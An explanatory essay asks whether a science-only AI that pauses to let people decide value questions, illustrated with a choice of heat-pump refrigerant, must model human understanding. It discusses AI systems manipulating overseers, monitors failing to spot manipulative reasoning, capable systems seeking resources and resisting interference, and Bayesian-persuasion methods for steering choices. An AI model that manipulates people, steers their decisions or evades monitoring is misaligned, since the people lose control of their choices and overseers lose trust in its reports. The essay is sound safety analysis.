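# Does Asking People to Choose Require an AI to Model Human Understanding?

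## What is a science-only AI, and why would it stop to ask people?

A science-only AI is an AI system that its developers train and use only for science, engineering and mathematics, keeping knowledge of people out of it as far as they can. The idea comes from AI safety research, where one long-standing worry is that a system much more capable than its overseers could mislead them. Misleading people requires some idea of what they believe and what would convince them, so a system that can design a heat pump but has very little information about people should be worse at misleading them.

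A science-only AI would still work for people, and technical work is full of choices that depend on what people value. Using physics, the system can calculate the fire risk of one design and the climate damage of another, but not how to weigh them against each other. A common remedy is to have the system stop at such points and let people decide. But asking someone a useful question normally takes some knowledge of that person, which the developers left out.

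That knowledge is called a human model, which means any information in a system that lets it predict what people believe, want, understand or will choose. Even a statistical record of which proposals people approve would count, though it is nothing like a simulated mind. A system can have more or less of this information.

### The case for leaving people out

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) gave the argument its best-known form in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a plan after a limited look. Human models capture these procedures. Much safety research relied on human models anyway, because nobody knows how to write human values down, and training a system on people's approval or behaviour avoids having to do so.

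In their main example, engineers want a very capable AI to design the mass transit system of a new city. They are not sure the AI is safe, so they first test it on data from an invented city, and then on stranger invented cities. The designs look reasonable and come with arguments, metrics and other supporting evidence. Should the engineers now run the AI on the real city and build what it proposes?

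For Kumar and Garrabrant, how far engineers can trust a design that looks good to them depends heavily on whether the system that produced it models people. The engineers can check the design only by their own judgment. A system that knows only about transit has no separate way to make a bad design attractive, so a design that looks good is probably good. If the system also models what engineers approve of, some of the design's appeal may come from that model. The engineers' check is then less independent of the design, so passing it is weaker evidence that the design is good.

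This is an argument about conditional probability, and some invented numbers make it concrete. Write G for "the design is good" and L for "the design looks good to the engineers". Bayes' rule gives

P(G | L) = P(L | G) P(G) / [P(L | G) P(G) + P(L | not G) P(not G)].

Suppose that half of all candidate designs are good, and that good designs look good 90% of the time. If bad designs look good 10% of the time, a design that looks good is good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If knowledge of the engineers raises that 10% to 80%, the probability falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%, barely above the initial 50%.

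Taking out the human model does not fully remove the problem. When engineers reject an odd design, debug the system and run it again, this process favours versions whose faults they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant concede this, but reply that this selection pressure is weaker because it acts only between rounds of debugging, while a system with a human model can work against the audit throughout its search for a design. They compare such a system to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. As the student's score rises, it becomes weaker evidence of what the student knows.

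They also worry about mistakes in building a system. An error makes a system's behaviour depend on its knowledge in ways nobody planned, so it matters what the knowledge is about. In their toy case, a flipped sign makes a system pursue the opposite of its objective, which does less harm if the objective was about puzzles than if it was about human welfare. Manipulation is the more realistic case. A system with a good psychological model can work out which loopholes its overseers will overlook and how they will react to what it does. Human modelling is, in their words, "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small departure from the intended design could turn modelling into manipulation.

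Kumar and Garrabrant do not call their arguments decisive, and they list difficulties with them. Modeling humans may be the best way to perform well on many tasks. Even a puzzle contains some information about whoever set it, and engineers can hardly state the task of designing a transit system without saying something about its riders. The most relevant difficulty here is specification, because either humans or systems that do not model humans must turn a vague, useful task into a precise one that makes no reference to people. Asking people to settle the open points seems a natural way for humans to do their share.

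By 2021 Garrabrant thought that the post had left out the strongest reason, which was how hard it is for an overseer to tell some kinds of thinking apart. If developers could see some of a system's internal workings, he thought, then with perhaps twenty years of serious effort they might learn to distinguish a very capable system's thinking about physics from its thinking about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that thinks about people to do its job from one that does so to manipulate them. By this reasoning, all thinking about people should be off limits, so that a monitor needs to detect only the subject of a thought, not its purpose.

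This argument seems better than the one from design space because nobody has to estimate how easily a harmless human model turns harmful. But it requires a monitor that can tell from a system's internals what the system is thinking about, and it works only while the system has no legitimate reason to think about people. If the system is allowed to think about people for even one purpose, such as writing a question for them, the monitor again has to judge why it is doing so.

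Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind who was more hopeful about oversight in general, accepted part of this. He thought that ignorance of people would make a system safer up to a level somewhat above human ability. He expected the protection to fail far beyond that level, because a system with goals may seek resources, which gives it a reason to learn about the world, including people. Garrabrant did not want to rely on the restriction forever either. He also granted that a system left to discover for itself how to reason could reason in ways its overseers find alien, which is a different danger.

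### STEM AI and its limits

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) turned the idea into an outline of a training scheme called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems from those fields. They would use transparency tools, which inspect what a neural network computes, to check that the model is not reasoning about anything outside its sandbox. Hubinger hoped that such a model could not trick people "to nearly the same extent" as one with complex models of human behaviour.

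He thought even the best possible STEM systems would probably be dangerous, because almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable system reasons to gain resources and resist interference. Safety would then depend on preventing such goal-seeking from arising in training. Keeping the system from modelling people might make this easier, since modelling an agent may make a model more agent-like. But the sandbox alone is not enough, because a model that works only on scientific problems could still build another model that works on other things.

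The remaining limits concern usefulness. A system confined to technical problems cannot do most of what people want from advanced AI, though Hubinger pointed out that protein folding or nanotechnology could bring larger economic gains than any other kind of advanced AI. A more serious problem is that STEM AI is the only one of his eleven proposals that cannot help with alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. That work requires thinking about people, and STEM AI's safety comes from not thinking about them. A society could therefore gain powerful technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without learning any more about how to make it safe.

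Today's leading general-purpose systems are far from this design. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of what people believe and how they persuade one another, and their developers usually train them further on human ratings. Narrow scientific tools come closer. AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, learned from protein sequences and measured structures, but it does only one job, and its users decide which proteins to study. A full science-only AI would learn from similar kinds of data but could carry out whole projects, which involve value judgments.

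### A value judgment inside an engineering task

Suppose a team asks a science-only AI to design a small heat pump. The design needs a refrigerant, the fluid that carries heat around the circuit by evaporating in one place and condensing in another. Four candidates are R-134a, a long-established fluorinated gas; R-1234yf, a newer one that replaces it in car air conditioning; propane; and carbon dioxide.

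Four properties matter for the example. Global warming potential is the heat that a kilogram of the gas traps over a set period, relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The flammability class is an industry code in which A1 gases do not spread flame, A2L gases are mildly flammable and A3 gases are highly flammable. Operating pressure affects how strong, and so how expensive, the equipment has to be. The last property is how much trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), a very persistent pollutant, forms when the gas breaks down in the air.

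The warming figure for R-134a comes from a 2022 assessment by a technical committee of the UN Environment Programme. *Global warming potential (GWP) of HFC refrigerants*, a table from the International Institute of Refrigeration (IIR), draws on that assessment, and Refindustry, a trade news site, reprints the values. The figure for R-1234yf comes from *Anthropogenic and Natural Radiative Forcing* (2014), by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. The propane figures come from *Effects of atmospheric degradation products from ultra-low GWP refrigerants*, by EFCTC, a fluorocarbon industry body. EFCTC has an obvious interest in how propane compares, but it takes the numbers from published research. Its *EEAP 2022* also repeats the TFA yields behind the UN's 2022 environmental assessment, and KTH, a Swedish technical university, lists the same yields.

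| Refrigerant | Warming potential over 100 years | Flammability class | Operating pressure | Share that becomes TFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-134a | 1,470 | A1 | Moderate | 7–20% |
| R-1234yf | Below 1 | A2L | Moderate | 100% |
| Propane | 0.018 direct; 9.5 with indirect effects | A3 | Moderate | None |
| Carbon dioxide | 1 (by definition) | A1 | High | None |

R-1234yf has little time to trap heat because it breaks down quickly in the air, but it breaks down entirely into TFA. It lasts about 10.5 days by the IPCC's figures, while R-134a lasts about 14 years. Propane and carbon dioxide cannot form TFA because they contain no fluorine, but propane is flammable and carbon dioxide needs high-pressure equipment.

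In any pair of gases from the table, each is better than the other on at least one property. All four are therefore on what engineers call the Pareto front, the set of options for which any alternative that is better on one property is worse on another, so the team cannot narrow the four to one with better calculations.

Some of the open questions are ordinary scientific ones. Umweltbundesamt (2026), the German environment agency, lists the warming potential of R-134a as 1,430 in the EU's regulation and 1,300 in the IPCC's fifth assessment. Project Drawdown, a climate research organisation, puts it at 1,530. *Trifluoroacetic acid formation from HFC-134a under atmospheric conditions* reports that atmospheric models also give different estimates of how much TFA the gas produces. Research can narrow these gaps, and none of these warming figures would change the team's decision.

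A refrigerant's warming figure also depends on the number of years counted. Refindustry's table puts R-134a at 4,060 over 20 years, nearly three times its 100-year figure of 1,470. Both numbers are correct, and choosing between them means deciding how much the next two decades matter compared with the rest of the century. Propane's figure also depends on whether it includes the gas's effects on methane and ozone as well as the heat it traps itself. Including those effects moves propane from far below carbon dioxide to well above it, although its 9.5 is still tiny beside R-134a's 1,470.

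To return a single answer, a design program also has to weigh different kinds of harm against each other. A propane leak endangers the people in the building, who may at least know about the risk. Warming and TFA spread much more widely and affect people who had no part in the decision. Any weights the program uses imply a judgment about whose risks count for how much.

Human experts make such judgments too, often in a single word. Salierno (2025), in *Assessment of Available Low Global Warming Potential Alternatives to F-gas Refrigerants*, a report for a Massachusetts state agency, lists ammonia with carbon dioxide and hydrocarbons among the "safer" alternatives to fluorinated gases. The same report describes ammonia as highly toxic to humans, with an elevated risk of immediate death when it leaks. These descriptions can both be true, since good equipment reduces that risk and the agency's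 task is to cut pollution. But calling ammonia "safer" depends on a judgment that acute, controllable dangers are preferable to persistent ones. Similarly, McMahon and Howard, in *Transitioning away from refrigerants that drive global warming is possible, study says*, write that the costs of switching to non-fluorinated gases are "outweighed", which depends on how someone chose to weigh them.

### Four steps in asking

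A decision point is a place in technical work where the facts leave several options open and the choice depends on what people value. The pause-and-ask remedy is to stop there and ask people a question. The presenter composes that question, and may be the scientific system, a separate program or a human analyst. The remedy has four steps, which may require quite different amounts of knowledge about people.

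The system first has to detect the decision point, and nothing in the engineering forces it to. A design program told to minimise warming potential over 100 years will return an answer and carry on, because whoever wrote that objective has already made the choice, perhaps without realising it. A rule that halts the system in unfamiliar situations would not catch this, because choosing a refrigerant is routine. Hubinger describes such a rule as part of a different proposal, in which an agent stops when it meets conditions too unlike its training.

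The menu is the set of options and attributes that people see, and published tables of refrigerants already differ a good deal in what they include. Project Drawdown's has columns for warming potential over both periods, atmospheric lifetime, ozone depletion, safety class and whether the substance belongs to the PFAS, a large family of persistent fluorinated chemicals. Salierno's also covers ammonia and water, and adds cost and manufacturing. His table shows that making the precursors of R-1234yf's chemical family requires carbon tetrachloride, a hazardous chemical. It also shows that the family costs 19 to 23 dollars per kilowatt of cooling capacity, against 2 to 4 for carbon dioxide, though carbon dioxide systems need a high initial investment. A homeowner who saw only the four properties in the heat pump example would know none of this, and might well choose differently if they did.

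The presenter then has to describe the options. EFCTC's *Scientific Assessment 2022* (2023) reproduces the UN ozone assessment's conclusions that TFA is persistent, that it has potential harmful effects on animals, plants and humans, and that its formation should rise over the coming decades. The conclusions also include that current concentrations in rain and ocean water are generally significantly below known toxicity limits. A presenter with room for only one line could accurately write either "a persistent pollutant on the rise" or "well below harmful levels". It could also accurately add that Germany has proposed that the EU classify TFA as toxic to reproduction, as Refindustry reports.

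Last, the presenter has to explain what would follow from each choice. R-134a's warming potential of 1,470 means little to most people. It is more helpful to say that a one-kilogram leak causes as much warming over a century as about one and a half tonnes of carbon dioxide, at least to someone who has a sense of how much a tonne of carbon dioxide is. Class A3 raises the same problem. "Highly flammable" is correct for propane, but a householder may picture a gas cylinder in the kitchen. Salierno lists propane and isobutane as the hydrocarbons in new household refrigerators, under an equipment standard meant to keep them safe. A householder who learns that the kitchen may already contain a flammable refrigerant will probably take a different view of the heat pump. To see that this fact is worth including, the presenter needs some idea of what the householder was picturing.

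## What counts as modeling human understanding?

A presenter who has an idea of what a householder pictures on reading "highly flammable" is already modeling a human, because the presenter can use that idea to predict what the householder believes. The presenter is also modeling humans when forecasting that a mention of the propane in household fridges will raise the share of householders who accept the heat pump from 30% to 60%. If developers ban both kinds of modeling, a science-only AI can hardly ask anyone anything, but if they allow both, they permit most of the modeling they wanted to prevent. Whether the pause-and-ask remedy defeats the restriction therefore depends on where between these two cases modeling people becomes a problem.

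### Values, understanding and responses

The householder might reject the propane heat pump because she cares more about fire than about the climate. She might wrongly believe that class A3 equipment often catches fire. Or she might understand the risk well but be put off by "highly flammable" in large type, when the same words in a table would not have deterred her. The first explanation concerns her values, the second her understanding, and the third how presentation affects her choice. A system can model any one of these without modeling the other two.

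Asking people to choose lets them supply the values themselves, so the system need not model those values. The presenter of the choice still has to make itself understood, so it has a good reason to model what people understand. It has much less reason to model how they will respond, except perhaps to check that its wording does not sway anyone.

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people want from how they judge results. This separates out values, but it doesn't separate what people understand from how they respond. That difference matters a lot for a presenter. Knowing that a reader has never heard of class A3 helps the presenter explain it, but not predict which explanation would sell the most propane.

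The three are hard to separate in data because a choice reflects all of them. The householder might judge the fire risk correctly and give it ten times the usual weight, or overestimate the risk tenfold and give it the usual weight. The refusal fits both explanations equally well. Filan (2020), introducing an interview with Shah about his research on this problem, points out that people do not pursue their goals optimally. Programmers could in principle specify how people fall short, but nobody knows exactly how they do. Shah's research tried to learn people's goals and their errors together. Until someone can do that reliably, a system that learns from a record of choices will learn how people respond, but its developers cannot assume that it has learned what people value.

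### A scale of human modelling

In 2019 Kumar and Garrabrant treated human modelling as a yes-or-no choice. They argued that developers should do it very well if it is a good idea and not at all if it is a bad one, so they should decide early in a design. When Shah discussed the question with Garrabrant two years later, Shah thought that a yes-or-no answer would lead to too many false statements. He proposed a scale from 0 to 10 for how much a system models people.

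Shah did not say what the numbers on his scale stand for. Four levels seem useful for a presenter. The percentages in the last row are invented.

| Level | What the presenter has | In the heat pump question |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed conventions | Rules that people wrote in advance | List the gases alphabetically and print the standard definition of each flammability class |
| General comprehension | Facts about how people in general take in information | Few people can picture a tonne of carbon dioxide, so add a comparison |
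| Audience beliefs | An estimate of what this audience thinks | This householder probably pictures a gas cylinder in the kitchen |
| Choice prediction | A forecast of what this audience will choose under each presentation | Mentioning the fridge raises acceptance from 30% to 60% |

Fixed conventions contain knowledge of people, but that knowledge comes from whoever wrote the conventions. The presenter cannot adapt it to the reader, and anyone can inspect it. A presenter that models the audience's beliefs can correct a misunderstanding or exploit one. A presenter that predicts choices doesn't need to model misunderstandings, because it can rank the possible wordings by their predicted results.

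A system does not have to reach these levels in order. A company that shows visitors two versions of a web page and counts the purchases can predict their choices without any account of what they believe. Similarly, Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model is a machine-learning model that predicts from a description of an outcome whether people will approve of it. Its predictions can differ for two descriptions of the same heat pump, so it already captures framing effects.

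Shah thought that a system's place on the scale depends mainly on its task, and much less on where its training feedback comes from, so a physics system would sit low and a sales system high. Garrabrant replied that human oversight brings in information about people whatever the task is. Shah partly agreed. He said that feedback on results alone can be fairly independent of people, but that process-level feedback, in which people judge how the system reached its result, carries a lot of information about them. He guessed that it would multiply the human information in a physics system by ten and add about 1% to that in a sales system, though he said he had made up the tenfold figure. If the guess is even roughly right, process-level feedback causes the largest proportional increase in systems that start with the least knowledge of people, so they have the most to lose from it. Shah's main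 criterion also suggests that pause-and-ask involves modeling people, because writing a question for a householder is a task about people, even during an engineering project.

A developer would like to measure the level directly. One candidate is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X | Y) is what remains of it once Y is known. Here X would be facts about people and Y the contents of the system. Garrabrant had suggested that transparency tools might look for something of this sort. When an audience member objected that it set too low a bar, he made clear that he had not meant it as the test of whether a system models people, only that a workable test would share some of its intuition. He also considered it intractable to compute, and thought that the right concept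 might not exist yet.

The measure is crude because it counts all information about people equally. An engineer sizing a heat pump needs to know how warm people like their rooms and how much hot water they use each hour. That can amount to thousands of numbers, which are nearly useless for persuading anyone to choose propane. The fact that one householder is afraid of gas is very little information, but it could be enough to steer her choice.

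### Holding, using and being rewarded

A system's level on the scale also does not determine whether it holds knowledge of people, uses that knowledge, or is rewarded for using it. A system holds the knowledge if someone could extract predictions about people from the system. It uses the knowledge if different knowledge would change its output. Its developers reward it for using the knowledge if they train or select it according to the choices its output produces.

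A general-purpose chatbot has a great deal of knowledge about people but uses hardly any of it to convert pounds to kilograms. A presenter does use such knowledge when it mentions the fridge because the householder seems to be picturing a gas cylinder. It is steering only if it selects information because of the choice that information will produce. One way to check is to tell the presenter that the fridge sentence makes householders less likely to accept propane. If it keeps the sentence, it was probably trying to correct a misunderstanding, but if it drops the sentence, it was trying to get householders to accept.

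Reward can also lead a system to steer people even if it has no model of them. Suppose a presenter has only ten fixed templates, none of which models anyone, and its developers keep whichever one gets answers fastest, write ten variations on it, and repeat. People answer quickly when one option looks obvious, so after a few rounds the surviving template may well make one option look obvious. Its wording then reflects what sways people, although the system has no explicit representation of this. Kumar and Garrabrant thought this selection pressure was weak because it acts only between rounds of debugging, but a product's developers may run such comparisons every day.

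Reward is the easiest of the three to inspect, because developers can read their own training code, while nobody can yet reliably identify a large network's purposes from its internals. Developers may still misjudge what their code rewards. For example, a score that measures only user satisfaction may reward questions that nudge people towards an answer, because people may be more satisfied with those than with questions that leave them undecided.

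### The prosecutor and the judge

Economists have worked out how much a persuader gains by knowing the audience. They use "persuasion" broadly. Kamenica (2019) defines it as influencing behaviour by providing information, which would include a plain and useful warning about leaks. The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011).

A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict and minds both kinds of error equally, so she convicts if she puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 or more. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report the full results. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why, and she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

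Without any evidence, she always acquits. If the investigation settles the question every time, which is full disclosure, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate test. Let the test flag every guilty defendant and also a share x of the innocent ones. After a flag, the judge's probability of guilt is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

This is at least 0.5 when 0.7x is at most 0.3, so x can be as high as 3/7. At that value, the test flags 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of all defendants, and the judge convicts everyone it flags.

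No other investigation gets him convictions in more than 60% of cases. The judge's probability of guilt, averaged over all the results she might see, must equal the 0.3 she started with. If she convicts in a share c of cases, and her probability of guilt is at least 0.5 each time, those cases alone contribute at least 0.5c to the average. So 0.5c cannot exceed 0.3, and c cannot exceed 0.6.

Out of 100 defendants, the judge convicts 60, and half of those are innocent. Nobody has lied to her and she has made no error of reasoning. But her verdict is correct in 70 cases, exactly as many as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. Only the prosecutor has benefited from the investigation. A presenter could do the same thing with a "low fire risk" label by applying it to as many of the riskier units as possible while the householder still trusts the label enough to rely on it.

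To design the test, the prosecutor needs two numbers: the judge's prior p and the threshold t at which she convicts. When p is below t, the same steps give

x = p(1 − t) / [(1 − p)t], with a conviction rate of p/t.

Full disclosure requires neither number. The difference shows up when the prior stays at 0.3 and the judge's threshold varies:

| Judge convicts at | Full disclosure | Best test for a judge at 0.5 | Best test for this judge |
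|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 60% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 0% | 50% |

In the bottom row, a flag from the test designed for another judge raises this judge's probability of guilt only to 0.5, so she acquits everybody. The prosecutor would have done better to disclose everything. Robertson finds a similar asymmetry with a judge who weighs the loss from a wrongful conviction more heavily than the gain from a just verdict. Persuasion can help the prosecutor even when the judge is extremely loss-averse, but only if the prosecutor does not underestimate her loss aversion.

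### What a less informed persuader can do

In *Robust Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Hu and Weng (2018) give the judge information of her own and have the prosecutor plan for the worst case. If he knows nothing about what she has learned, he cannot improve on full disclosure. She may already know the truth, and then no test will change her verdict. Full disclosure guarantees him the conviction rate he would get from such a judge.

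If the prosecutor knows only that the judge's private probability of guilt never falls below some value α, he can still benefit from persuasion by designing the test for a judge who is exactly at α. Hu and Weng show that this is his best rule as long as the shared prior is low enough. With the numbers from the trial, the test becomes full disclosure when α is 0, and he gets a conviction rate of 30%. He is guaranteed about 38% when α is 0.1 and 47.5% when it is 0.2, and at 0.3 he is back to 60%. The rate he can guarantee rises gradually as he knows more about the judge, which supports Shah's view that human modeling is a matter of degree.

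This result assumes a cautious prosecutor. An equally ignorant prosecutor who was willing to gamble could guess a threshold and would sometimes be right. Not knowing the audience makes persuasion unreliable, but only a persuader who cares about reliability will respond by disclosing everything.

The prosecutor can also learn about the judge from past decisions, without studying her mind. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), an inexperienced prosecutor does not know the prior but does know that the court convicts 40% of defendants. Suppose the court convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. Then the 40% it convicts are each at least 50% likely to be guilty, and the 60% it acquits are each at most 50% likely, so the overall rate of guilt must be between 20% and 70%. A science-only AI that logs how people answered its earlier questions would gather the same kind of evidence, even if nobody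 ever gave it a fact about psychology.

### Why full disclosure is not always available

The trial suggests that a presenter without a human model could simply disclose everything, but the trial involves only one question, and the judge can take in any answer without effort. Few technical decisions are like this. One objection in a LessWrong forum discussion of the persuasion model's relevance to persuasive AI, also titled *Bayesian Persuasion*, is that in most cases nobody can define the set of possible states of the world. If so, "everything" has no clear meaning, and somebody has to decide what to include.

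People with limited attention can choose badly even when the list is complete. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) study a well-meaning presenter whose audience must make an effort to process information. They prove that full information is always best if and only if there is just one issue. When there are several, people may focus on the wrong ones, and the presenter can sometimes improve their decisions by leaving information out.

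Their follow-up, *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), has an example with a teacher and a student. The correct answer to each exam question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student may answer with any number from −1 to 1, and loses marks according to the squared distance from the correct answer. Paying attention costs him κ times the squared distance between his beliefs before and after. He will bother to tell two messages apart only if

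difference between his answers ≥ √κ × distance between his beliefs.

Being sure of "true" is √2 away, as a belief, from being sure of "uncertain" and from being sure of "false". The resulting answers differ by 1 in the first case and by 2 in the second, so telling "true" from "uncertain" is worth the effort only when κ is at most 1/2, while telling "true" from "false" is worth it for κ up to 2. A student with a κ of 1 who receives all the answers in full will therefore not take them all in.

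The teacher wants only good exam results, but she may get the best ones by distorting the material. When attention takes fairly little effort, she should present some of the true or false questions as uncertain. When it takes more effort, she should exaggerate one side of the uncertain ones. To choose between these, she needs to know κ, which is a fact about the student. Knowing a typical value would count as general comprehension on the scale above, while knowing this particular student's value would go beyond it. So even a presenter with no interest in the outcome can need some knowledge of its audience once there is more than one issue. The heat pump table, for example, had sixteen entries for four gases and four properties, even without cost or manufacturing, and a householder who skims it may remember only the word "flammable".

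The judge is also unusually hard to persuade. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor can't do better with any other form of communication than with the best test. Because the judge reasons perfectly, rewording the same evidence doesn't affect her. Real people respond to wording, so choice prediction is probably more useful to a persuader than the trial example suggests.

A presentation can also be unfair when its designer knows nothing about the audience. A forensic laboratory that has never heard of the judge might use a test that happens to flag three in seven innocent defendants. If the prosecutor has no other evidence, the judge convicts 60% of defendants, just as if he had designed the test for her. Similarly, a convention of always printing warming figures over 100 years leaves out R-134a's much higher 20-year figure. A householder who cares most about the next two decades could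 choose that gas without learning of the higher figure.

Such accidents are still safer than steering in one respect, because nobody selected them for their effect on the choice. They need not all favour the same option, and they do not change when people become suspicious. Once someone notices the missing 20-year figure, one change to the rule corrects every later question. But a presenter with an accurate model of what this householder took "warming potential" to mean might have detected the problem before she chose.

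## Can a system recognise a decision point without knowing what people care about?

Before anyone can write a question about refrigerants, the system has to notice that there is a choice to put to people. One way is to estimate how much knowing what people want would improve the outcome, and to ask whenever the improvement justifies the effort of asking. Another is to watch for signs that can be recognised without that estimate, such as a step that nobody can undo.

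### The value of an answer

Decision theorists call the gain from an answer its value of information. Write U for how good an outcome is for the people concerned. A system that does not ask can at best choose the option with the highest average U, which gives it max E[U]. A system that asks can choose the best option for whichever answer it gets, which gives it E[max U] on average. It should therefore ask when

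E[max U] − max E[U] > cost of asking,

with both averages taken over the priorities that people might have.

Suppose the system has two heat pump designs, and the householder cares most about either the climate or fire safety, with equal probability.

| | Climate comes first | Fire safety comes first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Design B | 4 | 8 | 6 |

If the system doesn't ask, it should pick B, which has an expected value of 6. If it asks, it can build A for a householder who puts the climate first and B for one who puts fire safety first. These outcomes are worth 10 and 8, an average of 9. Asking therefore raises the expected value by 9 − 6 = 3, so the system should ask if the burden of asking is less than 3 in the same units.

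Physics supplies very little of this. It can predict how much gas leaks from each design and how easily the gas burns, but the 10 and the 0 describe how much people with different priorities would like the results. The equal odds are a claim about people too, and the value of asking depends heavily on them:

| Chance that climate comes first | Best choice without asking | Expected value without asking | Expected value with asking | Value of the answer |
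|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | B | 7.6 | 8.2 | 0.6 |
| 50% | B | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 90% | A | 9 | 9.8 | 0.8 |

If asking a question carries a penalty of 1, the system should ask only in the middle row. Two systems with the same information about heat pumps but different assumptions about householders would reach different conclusions about whether this is a decision point.

If developers try to avoid the problem by giving every priority the same probability, the result depends on how they divide up the list. Suppose they split fire safety into danger to the household and danger to the neighbours, with the same payoffs for both. The chance that climate comes first drops from a half to a third, and the value of asking drops from 3 to 2, although nothing about the house or its occupants has changed. Developers could instead ignore probabilities and look at the worst case. Design A could turn out 8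 worse than the alternative and B 6 worse, so the system would ask whenever asking would reduce the payoff by less than 6. This rule still needs the payoffs, and it gives a priority held by one person in a million as much weight as a common one.

A value-of-information trigger therefore needs a model of human values, which asking was supposed to make unnecessary. The model can be crude, and knowing that half of householders put the climate first would hardly help a system persuade anyone to choose propane. But an answer is worth little when the system can already predict it, as the top and bottom rows show, so to avoid needless questions the system has to get good at predicting answers. That leads towards choice prediction, the most dangerous level on the scale for a presenter.

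### Signs that need no estimate

A technical trigger is a condition the system can check without knowing why anyone cares about it. The system might stop when no option is at least as good as the others on every listed attribute, before an irreversible step, or when a quantity crosses a threshold that people set in advance.

Simple triggers of this sort are already in use. According to AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*, an entry in a catalogue of AI agents, Anthropic's coding agent needs the user's permission to run commands on the computer, edit files, or read files outside the folder where it started. A program can apply that list without knowing why users might object to losing a file, so the list is only a fixed convention on the scale of human modelling.

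The dominance trigger works well in the heat pump example. All four gases are on the Pareto front, so the system stops whoever the householder is. However, the result depends on how many attributes are listed. A short list will miss conflicts, while a long one turns nearly every comparison into a decision point. Suppose two designs are equally likely to be better on each of k independent attributes. The chance that one design is better on all of them is 2 × (1/2)^k, which is 1 in 8 for four attributes and 1 in 512 for ten.

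The trigger also responds to differences of any size. Carbon dioxide's warming potential of 1 counts against it when the alternative is propane at 0.018, though hardly anyone choosing a heat pump would care about that difference. Developers can tell the system to ignore small differences, but they must then decide what counts as small, since a 1% rise is trivial for noise but not for deaths from fire.

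### Ozone in 1930

Refrigerators in the 1920s mostly used ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide, all toxic, and leaks killed people. Around 1930 a General Motors team led by the engineer Thomas Midgley introduced a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), a compound of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. It did not burn and was far less poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them up and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production.

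Suppose a science-only AI had compared refrigerants in 1930 on the engineers' own criteria of toxicity, flammability and performance. The dominance trigger would probably have found no conflict, because the new gas matched or beat the old ones on the safety properties people were worried about. The gas would not have crossed any threshold for toxicity or flammability either. A rule about irreversible steps might have flagged it, if someone had written the rule broadly enough to cover the release of very long-lived gases. But the system could then have told people only that the gas would stay in the air for a long time. Since nobody knew of any harm from this, they would very likely have told the system to go ahead.

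A model of human understanding would not have helped in 1930. People already cared about skin cancer, but nobody knew that a refrigerant could affect it, so no estimate of U would have included the connection. The missing fact was about atmospheric chemistry, which a science-only AI should be good at.

Suppose the system had worked out the chemistry. It would also have worked out many other effects of the gas, such as small changes in the chlorine content of rain and in how the air absorbs infrared light, and it would have had to pick out the loss of ozone as the one to report. Science can establish that ozone blocks ultraviolet light and that ultraviolet light damages skin, but the system would have to learn from people that they mind damaged skin. One general entry on a list of concerns would be enough. The entry "human health" would have covered ozone loss as soon as the chemistry was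 known, but "poisonous to breathe" would not have.

*Thoughts on Human Models* similarly argues that explicit objectives usually leave out things people care about. General entries such as "human health" reduce this danger, but almost every engineering choice affects human health a little, so a system that stopped for every such effect would never finish.

### Too many forks

A research project involves choices of solvent, sample size, statistical test and computer model, and many of them affect somebody's interests slightly. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how AI agents handle incomplete instructions, describes long tasks as taking dozens or hundreds of successive actions. It notes that asking questions interrupts people and delays the work, and that asking too many makes users lose confidence in the agent. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues,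 2026) cites a proof by Plaut and colleagues that an agent must keep asking at a linear rate or risk catastrophe. At a linear rate, a project ten times as long needs ten times as many questions.

People tend to stop approving every step as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving actions to watching for trouble. It concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This conclusion suits Anthropic, which sells the agent, but the behaviour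 is what one would expect of busy people. Watching for trouble works fairly well in software, where a bad change often fails a test, but it could miss a heat pump designed around the wrong priority, because the pump would still pass all its tests.

A system that stopped only for irreversible steps would ask few questions, but many of its stops would be in the wrong places. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, according to Claude's classification. At that rate, a project of 10,000 steps would stop 80 times, which a research team could handle. But Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which may not matter. Choosing to measure a gas's warming effect over 100 years instead of 20 can be undone at any time, yet it may determine which gas goes into a million homes.

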